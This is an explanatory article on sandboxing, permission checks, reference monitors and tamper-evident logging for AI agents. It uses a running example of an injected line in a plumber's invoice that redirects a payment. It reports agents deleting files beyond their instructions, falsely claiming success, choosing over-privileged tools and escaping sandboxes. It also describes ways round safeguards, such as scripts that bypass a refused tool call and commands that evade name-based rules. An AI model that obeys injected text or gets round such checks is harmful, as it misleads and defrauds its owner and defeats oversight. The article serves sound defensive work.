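# Verifiable Logging and Permissions for AI Agents on Users' Systems

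## What agents can do on a user's computer, and what there is to verify

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending mail or spending money. It acts for an owner, who may be a person or an organisation, and usually uses the owner's own passwords and permissions. Verifiable logging and permissions are technical methods for restricting what an agent can do and recording what it has done, so that someone other than the agent's maker can check both. Most of these methods predate agents and come from operating-system access control, the public logs that expose wrongly issued website certificates, and hardware that can sign a statement about the software it is running.

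Training models to behave well is the more familiar approach. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan calls this training necessary but expects it to fall short in practice. It may not carry over to situations that developers did not foresee, and competition may push companies to release agents too early. As a backup, Chan proposes changing the environment in which agents act. An agent that sets out to defraud someone still has to contact the victim and get the money moved, and other systems can block it at either step.

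### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output, usually text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes text to it and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model takes its context, which is the transcript so far, as input and outputs a tool call, which is the name of a tool and its arguments, for example `pay(amount=180, currency="EUR", to_account="...")`. The harness runs the code behind that tool and appends the result to the context. The model then takes the longer context as input and outputs another tool call or a final answer.

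Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for its own models. A model's request therefore always passes through conventional software, which people wrote and can inspect, before it has any effect. At that step, a program can block the action, hold it for approval or record it.

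The tool determines whose software carries out the action. Shell commands and file edits normally run in the harness on the user's side. Web search, page fetching and code execution can instead run on Anthropic's servers, where a single request may trigger several actions before any reply comes back. The user's harness then receives a list of what ran, usually too late to stop any of it.

Tools also differ in how much one call can do. Bouras and colleagues sort the effects of a coding agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Executing commands is by far the broadest category, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, install packages or rewrite a project's history. The harness handles one line of text, but the program that line starts may do thousands of things.

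### Whose rights the agent uses

Operating systems grant rights to user accounts. Any program a user starts, including an agent's harness, runs under that user's account and can open whatever the user can. This arrangement does not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the model initiated. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its command-line agent, lists any command the user could run among the things the agent can access. Claude Code can ask before its file tools touch anything outside the working folder. But that boundary is only a permission prompt, as Anthropic points out in its security guidance, and a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

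Agents on company servers similarly inherit access from their environment. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists keys and tokens in environment variables, permission to run commands and trigger workflows, network access to internal services, and the ability to change shared databases and configuration.

A program has ambient authority when it can act on a resource just by naming it. Text editors have ambient authority, but this rarely matters because the user picks the file. With an agent, the harness holds the user's privileges while the model chooses which resources to name. Bouras and colleagues classify this as a confused-deputy problem, in which someone else manages to direct how a program uses its legitimate powers.

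Agents can be given narrower access. Anthropic runs its cloud sessions in isolated virtual machines, each holding a short-lived credential for that session only, and keeps the user's credential for GitHub, a code-hosting service, outside the machine. On a laptop, an agent can be restricted with a sandbox, in which the operating system or hardware limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach. Letting an agent inherit all of the user's access takes no work, whereas someone has to set these limits, and any limit may block something the task turns out to need.

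### Errors and injected instructions

Because an agent inherits its user's rights, a small mistake can do a lot of damage. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Two months earlier, Cross reports, Claude Code had deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to modify only a test copy. Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both attribute that deletion to a junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another, so that deleting files in the copy can delete files in the original. Neither account involves an attacker. Anthropic has attributed other incidents to an "overeager"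 model that took initiative in ways the user had not intended.

Baude recovered the files because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, which helps undo a bad edit. But a snapshot on the laptop cannot reverse a change to a remote database or a bank transfer.

Prompt injection adds an adversary, who places text in data the agent reads to get it to follow the adversary's instructions. Restricting an agent to its owner's instructions would address this but leave the agent of little use. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents, like programs that load plug-ins while running, have to pick up new instructions as they work. For example, they learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and a task description may send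 them to a second document. A harmful injection differs from a useful new instruction in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. The origin of a sentence in an agent's context is hard to establish, whereas a browser can usually identify which server supplied a script.

How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on the software around the model. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in software projects and ran a coding agent on repair tasks. Under each of three conventional permission schemes, the agent carried out the injected action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. When the harness checked every tool call against permissions fixed before the agent read any file contents, the agent carried out the injected action in only 3 of 75 runs and completed about as many repairs as under the conventional schemes.

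### The plumber's invoice

Suppose an owner's agent has access to mail, files, a command line and a payment service. The owner asks it to find the plumber's invoice and pay the 180 euros due. The agent searches the mailbox, saves the attached invoice and reads it. The plumber's account number is at the top, but further down somebody has inserted a line, worded like an office notice, saying that the firm has changed banks and payment should go to a different account. If the agent follows this instruction, it calls the payment tool with the amount the owner gave and a thief's account number.

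Little about that call looks wrong, because the task requires the payment tool, the sum is correct, and the owner expected the agent to take the account number from the invoice. A rule that the agent must ignore everything in the invoice would also stop the honest payment. The thief needed only a way to get a document into the mailbox, not access to the owner's computer.

Researchers have tested similar cases. AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for prompt injection, contains a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a hidden message. The message is written as if it came from the user and requests a transfer to another account. *NOMOS* (2026), which proposes an automatic policy check on tool calls, includes a trace in which an agent follows the hidden message and requests a transfer of 50 to the attacker's account under the subject "Spotify Premium". The check blocked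 the call because the user had not named the recipient and the recipient did not appear in the account's transaction history. *AutoDojo* (2026) runs the same bill through a filter that removes the suspicious block before the agent reads it, and tests that filter against an adaptive attack with the same aim but different wording.

The nearest match is a scenario in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested automated attack tools on existing open-source agents. An invoice contained a note meant to redirect the payment from the real vendor to an attacker called Alice. In one run, the agent selected Alice as payee and then stopped to ask the user for confirmation, as its standing instructions required. The test ended there, so nobody knows whether a user would have noticed the name. None of the twelve runs in the main evaluation ended in a payment to Alice. The agent ran on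 GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested three recent models on ten AgentDojo tasks. The models never obeyed the suite's own attack text, which conspicuously claims to come from the user. Lia and Dipta then replaced it with a plain request from someone involved in the task, such as a friend asking that a refund go to a sister's account instead. The models complied in 24 to 34 of 40 runs. (Lia and Dipta reserve the word "injection" for a different kind of planted text, but both kinds count under the broader definition above.) The instructions forbade the agents from asking for confirmation, the safeguard that stopped the payment to Alice. Even so, the line about a change of banks is much more like the friend's request than like the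 old attack text, and it would be unwise to rely on the model to recognize the deception.

### Four claims

People who call an agent's conduct "verified" may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the agent could not have done anything forbidden, that it did what the record shows, that a particular piece of software enforced the rules and kept the record, or that what the agent did was safe.

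The claim that the agent could not have done anything forbidden covers every run that might have occurred, including runs under attack, so it needs an argument about the mechanism. The policy, a machine-readable rule that specifies which actions to allow, refuse or hold for approval, must forbid the right things. A reference monitor, a component that checks every action and that the agent can neither bypass nor alter, must be on every path to the payment service. If the agent can also pay by typing a command that uses the owner's stored bank token, a check on the payment tool establishes very little. A history with no forbidden actions also establishes very little. Zhou and colleagues caution that when an attack tool fails, the failure does not show that the agent is secure.

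Verifying what an agent did requires a record from a more reliable source than the agent. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models and found that the share of runs in which the agent reported success on an unfinished task, or claimed an action it had never taken, rose from 27.4% in an undisturbed environment to 61.4% when they planted several hazards in it. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues ignored the agent's statements and checked the bank's own data for a new transaction. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record detectable, but it does not show whether somebody left out an entry or wrote a false one to begin with.

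Another thing to verify is which software was running. Reading the published code of a harness and its policy doesn't tell the owner whether that code was running when the money was transferred. Attestation, a signed proof of which software a machine is running, usually rooted in hardware, provides evidence of this, but not of whether the software is any good.

An agent can still send 180 euros to the thief when the policy allows payments of up to 200 euros, the reference monitor enforces it without a gap, the log is intact and complete, and attestation confirms that the published software is running. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that their own system limits the actions an agent can take but does not make every permitted action safe. Judging safety also requires knowing what the owner wanted and what the payment led to, and signatures and log formats do not provide that information.

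Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, a design for a logging and permission system on personal computers, divides the problem another way, into knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that actions stayed within authorised bounds. The distinction between knowing and proving is useful because an owner who trusts the laptop may know exactly where the money went but have no proof that a bank would have to accept. A log can support the claim that an agent stayed within its bounds, but not the stronger claim that it could not have left them.

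### Who has to convince whom

Once the 180 euros have gone astray, the people involved have reasons to doubt each other. The owner wants the money back and might deny having approved the transfer. The operator, the party that runs the agent's software, would prefer a record that shows approval. The model developer would prefer that the fault lie in the harness or in the owner's settings. The bank is a service, an outside system that the agent calls, and it will point to the valid credential that came with the request. Whoever keeps the log could edit it in anyone's favour. An outside auditor, perhaps an accountant or an expert for a court, was not present and has no reason to believe any of them.

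On a private laptop, the owner is also the operator and log keeper. Claude Code, for instance, saves each message, tool call and result in a plain text file in the user's home folder. This file is useful for finding out what went wrong, but the bank cannot rely on it as evidence against the owner's interest, because the owner can edit it. The agent can edit it too if it runs commands with the owner's rights and no sandbox or rule keeps it out of that folder.

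A guarantee is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the adversary's powers and the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Zhang defines the trusted computing base as the kernel (the program that checks actions and writes the log) and the processor and storage beneath it. Zhang treats the agent as an adversary and argues that it cannot alter entries once the kernel has written them. The system does not defend against a person with full administrative control of the machine, who can stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the log from scratch. So the log may be enough for an owner who distrusts the agent, but not for a bank that distrusts the owner.

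Bouras and colleagues assume an attacker who can steer what the model requests but cannot modify the harness or its table of permissions. They note that if the agent may run a project's tests, the test program will execute whatever code the project contains. Their check does not cover that code, and only a sandbox can restrict what it does.

When a system relies on a language model to enforce its rules, the model can become part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee is then probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule. In auto mode, Claude Code's usual setting at the terminal, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. This review may prevent a good deal of harm, but it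 cannot establish that the agent was unable to do anything forbidden.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of an account number gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Zhang's system assumes this property, called collision resistance. Someone who keeps only the hash of the plumber's invoice can therefore check later whether a file is that same invoice. The check fails if the person who changed the file could also replace the hash. A hash also does not hide content that others can guess, since anyone who suspects that an entry records a payment of 180 euros to a certain account can hash that entry and compare.

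A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the data, in practice over its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The verifier must know whose public key it is. The check does not show that the signed statement is true, or that the key's rightful owner used it. If the owner's private key is in a file on the laptop, the agent can read it and sign with it, so a signed order to pay a thief is weak evidence that the owner agreed. A receipt signed by the bank is better evidence that the transfer took place, because neither the agent nor the owner can produce one.

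## The check that every action must pass

A signed receipt can show that 180 euros left the owner's account, but only a check before the transfer can prevent it. The standard for such checks goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The report describes the main threat as a legitimate user who can run any program on the machine and uses one to take control of the operating system. An agent with a command line is in much the same position, because it runs arbitrary programs under a legitimate account and may be following a stranger's instructions.

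### The reference monitor

The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that allows or denies every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource. Programs must have no way to reach a resource without passing this check, and they must not be able to alter the monitor's code or rules. The monitor must also be small enough to analyse and test completely.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that help explain these conditions. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check on every attempt, not only the first, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) stress in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. Permission to pay the plumber once should not cover a second payment or a different account. Tools also need repeated checks, because a publisher can change a tool's description after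 the user has approved it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the tool's definition to match the one the user approved at every call.

Saltzer and Schroeder give a practical reason for keeping the component small. A mistake that leaves an improper route open causes no trouble in normal use, because normal users do not try improper routes. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is not much code. Attack exercises are no substitute for this reading, because a failed attack proves little. Anderson reports that every known team of testers had broken into its target.

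Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse any action that no rule allows. If the author of the rules forgets a case, the agent fails at something it should have been able to do, and the owner will probably notice. If the default were to allow actions, the same oversight would permit something that should be refused, and nobody would notice.

Anderson's panel was convinced that controls added to an existing system would not withstand a malicious user. Permissions for agents are largely added in this way, since ordinary operating systems give a program all of its user's access and developers then try to remove some of it.

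### Instructions to the model

Owners often write a restriction into the agent's prompt, such as never paying an account they have not named. This restriction meets none of the three conditions. The model receives it as input along with the invoice, and nothing forces the output to comply. The agent that deleted 48,000 project files had instructions to modify only a test copy. Text in the invoice can also counteract the restriction. And no one can inspect a model with billions of parameters the way a programmer inspects a few hundred lines of code.

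If a model usually follows a rule but not always, an attacker can search for the exceptions. Christodorescu and colleagues add that this search can be efficient. Language models operate in continuous spaces, so an attacker can use optimisation methods to find an input that looks harmless but causes a violation.

Instructions and training remain useful because they reduce the number of bad requests that the check has to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

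### Where the check can sit

A payment passes through several layers of software between the model and the bank, and developers can put a check at any of them.

A check in the harness has the most context: the tool name, the arguments, the transcript and usually the owner's original request. For a payment, it can compare the payee with accounts the owner has paid before. But it cannot control what a program does once it has started, and it doesn't cover tools that run on the model developer's servers. The owner also has to trust the whole harness. The harness usually runs under the same account as the agent's commands, so a command that can edit the harness's settings can loosen the rules. For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's settings files, even where the owner has allowed writes to the folder that contains them.

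A tool gateway is a separate program between agents and the services that provide their tools. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A gateway can apply one set of rules to all of an organisation's agents, and it can run on a machine that the agents cannot modify. It receives tool names and arguments, but it receives the owner's request only if the harness passes it on. Any command that contacts the bank directly bypasses the gateway. Its checks also depend on the honesty of each tool's provider, because a tool with a harmless description can do something else when it runs.

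Below these layers, programs call the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and make network connections. A sandbox at this level covers every program that a command starts, regardless of programming language. The kernel receives file paths and network addresses but no information about purpose, so a request to delete lecture notes has the same form as a request to delete temporary files. The owner has to trust the kernel, and the kernels of ordinary laptops are far too large to meet Anderson's third condition.

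The kernel does have the advantage of working with the actual file. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a path, `exports/latest`, that appears to lie inside a permitted folder but links to payroll data elsewhere. A check on the text of the path would let it through. The junction behind the 48,000 deleted files worked similarly. On Linux, Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, opens each permitted path and holds on to the underlying file object so that nobody can substitute another later. Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that this protection is not guaranteed for files on a Windows drive, although Zed's developers could not exploit the gap in their tests.

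A virtual machine gives the agent an entire simulated computer. The software that runs the machine handles disk blocks and network packets, so it has almost no information about the agent's individual actions. If that software and the hardware work correctly, the virtual machine can keep the agent away from anything not placed inside it. Containers, a lighter form of isolation, share the host's kernel. OpenAI uses them for the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the container holds secrets only while it installs software, and the system removes them before the agent starts work.

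A firewall or proxy at the network boundary handles all traffic that leaves the machine. Unless it decrypts the traffic, it can check little more than the destination and the amount of data. Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic cautions that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read complete web requests. Christodorescu and colleagues consider these requests a suitable level for rules about browser agents, because a request specifies the page and the action, while the screen coordinates of a click mean little by themselves. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies rules to these requests using information from website developers. Checks at the network boundary can't protect local files from deletion. The owner also has to trust every permitted service, and data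 can easily leave through a site such as GitHub, where anyone can upload files.

The lower layers are hard to avoid but handle only files, processes and connections. A rule about which invoice to pay needs the higher layers, which cover only the actions that come through them. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. A sensible design uses a low layer to close every route except one and puts the detailed check on that route. In the plumber's case, the sandbox would stop the agent's commands from connecting to the bank or accessing the bank token. Only the payment tool, running as a separate process, could do both, and a gateway in front of it would check the payee. The gateway would meet the condition that no route avoids it only because the sandbox had closed the others.

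### Confining the tools

MCP servers, the programs that provide tools under that standard, often run on the user's own computer with all of the user's rights. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting them roughly as Android restricts apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user then narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound starts the server in a container with no other privileges, and aborts the run if the agent asks for a permission the manifest does not cover.

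Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private key for remote logins. Without restrictions, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it anywhere, and under the full sandbox it could not read the key either. AgentBound also stopped a maps server whose code replaced Google's address with an attacker's.

It could not stop an attack through a server that tells the time. The server's description contained an instruction to redirect all cryptocurrency transfers to a "privacy proxy" address. A model that followed this instruction would use another server's legitimate transfer tool and contact a permitted service, and only the recipient would be wrong. The plumber's invoice poses the same problem, and restrictions on files and hosts cannot solve it.

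Confinement added well under a millisecond to a typical operation and a few tenths of a second to server startup. The manifests are a bigger problem than this delay. Language models generated them for 296 popular servers, of which 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. The general capabilities therefore restrict most servers rather little, and the protection comes from the particular folders and addresses that the user chooses.

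The generated manifests agreed with manually written ones on 96.5% of individual capabilities across 48 servers. Most disagreements were omissions, which would break a tool but not expose the user. Bühler and colleagues also asked the servers' developers to judge the manifests, and report 80.9% accuracy. This is much weaker evidence, because 74% of their 96 enquiries went unanswered and the figure is based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections.

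AgentBound's trusted computing base includes Docker (the container software), the Linux kernel's isolation features and the software that runs the servers' code. The network restrictions take effect only after the container has downloaded and installed the server, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

### Boundaries and approvals in coding agents

Current coding agents combine a sandbox, which determines what a command can access, with an approval setting, which determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. The table compares local versions of three agents, based on their makers' documentation from June to October 2026.

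| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start, once the user turns the sandbox on | Commands that the model generates | Terminal commands and web fetches |
| Where commands can write by default | Project folder and a temporary folder | Current workspace, including temporary folders | Project folder and a temporary folder |
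| Network access by default | No hosts until someone approves them | Off | Blocked until the user approves it |
| Who decides on exceptions | The user or, in auto mode, a second model | The user or, if configured, a reviewer model | The user, for one action, one conversation or permanently |

All three protect at least part of the project's version-control data, which can contain commands that run later.

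Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals. With approvals set to `never`, it stops asking for approval but stays inside the sandbox the user has chosen. OpenAI defines "full access" as removing both the sandbox and the approval prompts. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI has a network policy that permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

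In Claude Code the settings interact more. Its auto-allow mode runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt because the sandbox already limits the damage they can do. However, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. If the owner has a rule that approves all `curl` commands, often used to fetch web pages, that rule also approves the rerun. The owner wanted fewer prompts but has also, perhaps unknowingly, let `curl` run outside the sandbox. A stricter setting disables these reruns.

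Some defaults also conflict with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the agent runs commands without it unless the owner has changed a setting. Zed may do the same on Linux and show a warning. Claude Code does not support its sandbox on native Windows, where junctions like the one in the 48,000-file deletion exist. Even when the sandbox is on, commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files that the owner has not listed for protection.

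Claude Code's sandbox also does not cover the agent's built-in file tools or local MCP servers, so a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool from reading it. To put everything inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the separate package that the sandbox is built on.

Even a boundary around the whole agent would not cover the owner's other programs. Zed gives the example of an agent that adds a harmful script to a Makefile, a file of build instructions. The agent's permissions allow the edit, and the script runs with the owner's full rights when the owner next builds the project in an ordinary terminal. The owner can guard against this by reviewing the agent's changes before building, or by building the project inside a sandbox too.

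Whether a setting is tamper-proof depends on who might want to change it. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, users cannot override an administrator's deny rule, but they can expand what sandboxed commands are allowed to read unless an administrator locks that setting too. Without the lock, the read restriction may still hold against the agent, but an auditor could not assume that every employee had left it in place.

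### Forbidden commands and a home-made payment tool

A rule that forbids a command by name is easy to write but can be easily avoided. The UT Austin slides give the example of a rule against `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder and everything in it. The rule blocks commands that begin with those characters, but it does not stop another shell from running the same command or a script from deleting the files itself. Similarly, if a rule stops the Read tool from opening the owner's login keys, an agent can still print them with `cat`, a standard program for displaying files.

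The instructor's own settings, which the slides advise students not to copy, approve every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones. The slides describe the forbidden list as a guardrail against accidents, and the instructor actually relies on saving work elsewhere and reviewing changes. That description seems fair, because nobody can list all the ways to delete a file on a machine that can run arbitrary programs. A rule meant to withstand an attack therefore has to restrict the effect, for example by preventing any write outside the project folder.

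A harder case arises if the gateway refuses the thief's account number and the invoice agent writes a short script that sends the same payment request straight to the bank. It might do this because of the injected text, or because the model treats the refusal as an error to work around. The harness receives a command to run a script, not a call to the payment tool. A check that reads the script first might catch the request, but code can assemble an address from fragments, as the malicious maps server in the AgentBound tests did with numeric character codes.

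The network boundary can stop the script if the bank is not a permitted host. But if the owner has permitted the bank so that the agent can download statements, the payment also gets through unless the proxy decrypts the traffic and can distinguish payments from statement requests.

Hiding the bank token helps only partly. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a credential and have its proxy insert the real value into requests to chosen hosts. The script then cannot copy the token and send it elsewhere. But if the bank is one of those hosts, the script can still pay the thief, because the proxy inserts the token into matching requests from any program. The owner can rely on the gateway's check only if the payment tool is the only program that can both connect to the bank and use the token.

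### What a monitor can enforce

Even a reference monitor that meets all three conditions has limits. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record of past steps but no information about later steps or other ways the run could have gone. Schneider proved that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens.

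To state this exactly, treat a run as a sequence of steps σ and a policy P as the set of permitted runs. P is a safety property if every forbidden run reaches a point after which nothing can make it permissible:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is a finite initial part α of σ such that, for every continuation τ, ατ ∉ P.

Without such a point, the monitor would have to either let a forbidden run continue or stop some runs that would have complied. Even a safety property can be enforced only if the monitor can detect the bad step and prevent it.

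"The agent never pays an account outside the owner's list" is a safety property. The first payment to another account violates it permanently, and a monitor on the payment route can block that payment. An agent that does nothing also satisfies this property. "The plumber eventually receives the money" is a liveness property, which requires a good event to happen at some point. A monitor can never establish that this property has been violated, because the payment could still arrive later. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a violation, but stopping the agent at that point does not pay the plumber.

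A monitor of this kind also cannot enforce some prohibitions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* requires that what an agent learns from one server not influence its behaviour towards another without explicit authorisation. Whether it did depends on what the agent would have done had it learned something else, which a single run does not show. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example that a program may send nothing after reading a certain file. Such a rule would keep the contents of the invoice from leaking, but it would also stop the agent from paying the plumber after opening the invoice.

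## Rules for single actions and rules that follow data

A permission is the right to perform a type of operation on a particular resource, such as reading a mailbox or sending money from an account. Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An owner can apply this by working out which permissions the agent's task needs and withholding the others, instead of stopping all payments once the agent has opened an invoice.

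### The confused deputy

A program can misuse a permission that it properly holds. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

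Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, and Bouras and colleagues apply the term to agents. The compiler had one permission for its own bookkeeping and another from the user's request, and the system did not record which one it was using when it opened a file.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it, and which no program can forge. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. In the plumber's case, the payment tool would accept only payee references that the owner or the bank had created, so the thief could not redirect the payment by writing a different account number into the invoice. But the owner or the bank would have to create a reference before the agent could pay a new plumber.

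### What models choose for themselves

Least privilege would need little enforcement if models followed it unprompted. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. Any one of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the user wants to enrol a student in a biology course, and the tools range from an adviser's enrolment form to an administrator's command that overrides every check. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the tools with ordinary permissions were sufficient.

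Each narrower tool returned a temporary error on its first use, while the broader tools worked on the first try. The agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool before trying all the narrower ones.

All eleven models used a broader tool in some scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It was above 30% for six of the eleven models and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors accounted for much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one narrower tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

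Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level before escalating. This lowered the rate in the three small Qwen models they tested, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. Training the models worked better. The team fine-tuned them on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with the narrower tools. The rate fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with little loss of general ability. The training environment had the same pattern of errors as the test, so part of the gain may not carry over to tools that fail in other ways.

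General safety training did not have this effect. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing low-privilege tools for harmless ones seem to be separate skills. Even the best of the trained models took unnecessary privileges in almost a fifth of scenarios, so an owner who wants least privilege has to enforce it outside the model.

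### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the restriction in software between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The software checks each call without using a language model. It applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that matches no rule.

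When Progent refuses a tool call, by default it sends the agent an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish the legitimate part of a task, but it also encourages the agent to look for workarounds. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it does not cover tools built into the agent.

Organisations, developers and users can write fixed rules, ranked so that a lower-ranking rule cannot allow what a higher-ranking one forbids. Nobody can write a policy by hand for every task, so a language model drafts one from the owner's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside text.

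Some tasks need more permissions than the user's request indicates. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules for both. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails then turns out to contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

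That email could lead the drafting model to propose a rule for sending mail. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks whether an update would allow any new calls, considering all possible arguments of each tool. An update that would do so is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their tests, 6% of updates were expansions.

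This guarantee depends on the first draft and on the approvals. The solver cannot prove that the drafting model initially gave the agent only what it needed. If someone approves every expansion, the comparison restrains nothing. Shi and colleagues used that setting for their main results to simulate a careless user, so those results reflect strict enforcement of the drafting model's judgement rather than monotonic confinement.

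### A policy for the plumber's invoice

In Progent's notation, a policy for the invoice task might contain these rules:

```
allow search_mail      when { query == "plumber invoice" }
allow save_attachment  when { folder == "invoices" }
allow read_file        when { path match "invoices/.*" }
allow pay              when { amount <= 200 and currency == "EUR" }
```

The conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so to limit the agent to one payment, either the checker must keep a count or an update must remove the `pay` rule after the first payment. With either change, the agent cannot send 2,000 euros, pay twice or forward the mailbox. It can still send 180 euros to the thief, because the policy does not restrict `to_account`.

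The owner's request contains no account number, so the first draft of the policy cannot specify one. A list of earlier payees would supply the account of a plumber the owner has paid before. For a new plumber, the policy can specify the account only after the agent has read the invoice, much as Progent did with the Slack recipient. If the injected line leads the drafting model to insert the thief's account, the new policy lets the agent pay only the thief. The solver still accepts this policy, and nobody has to approve it, because it allows fewer calls than the old one.

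### Labels for origin and readership

The policy has no information about where the account number came from. Information-flow control provides this information by labeling every piece of data and computing each result's label from the labels of its inputs. A rule can then refer to an argument's label as well as its value.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as U (untrusted) if an outsider could have influenced it, and T (trusted) otherwise. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

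With ⊔ for the combination of two labels, integrity follows these rules:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

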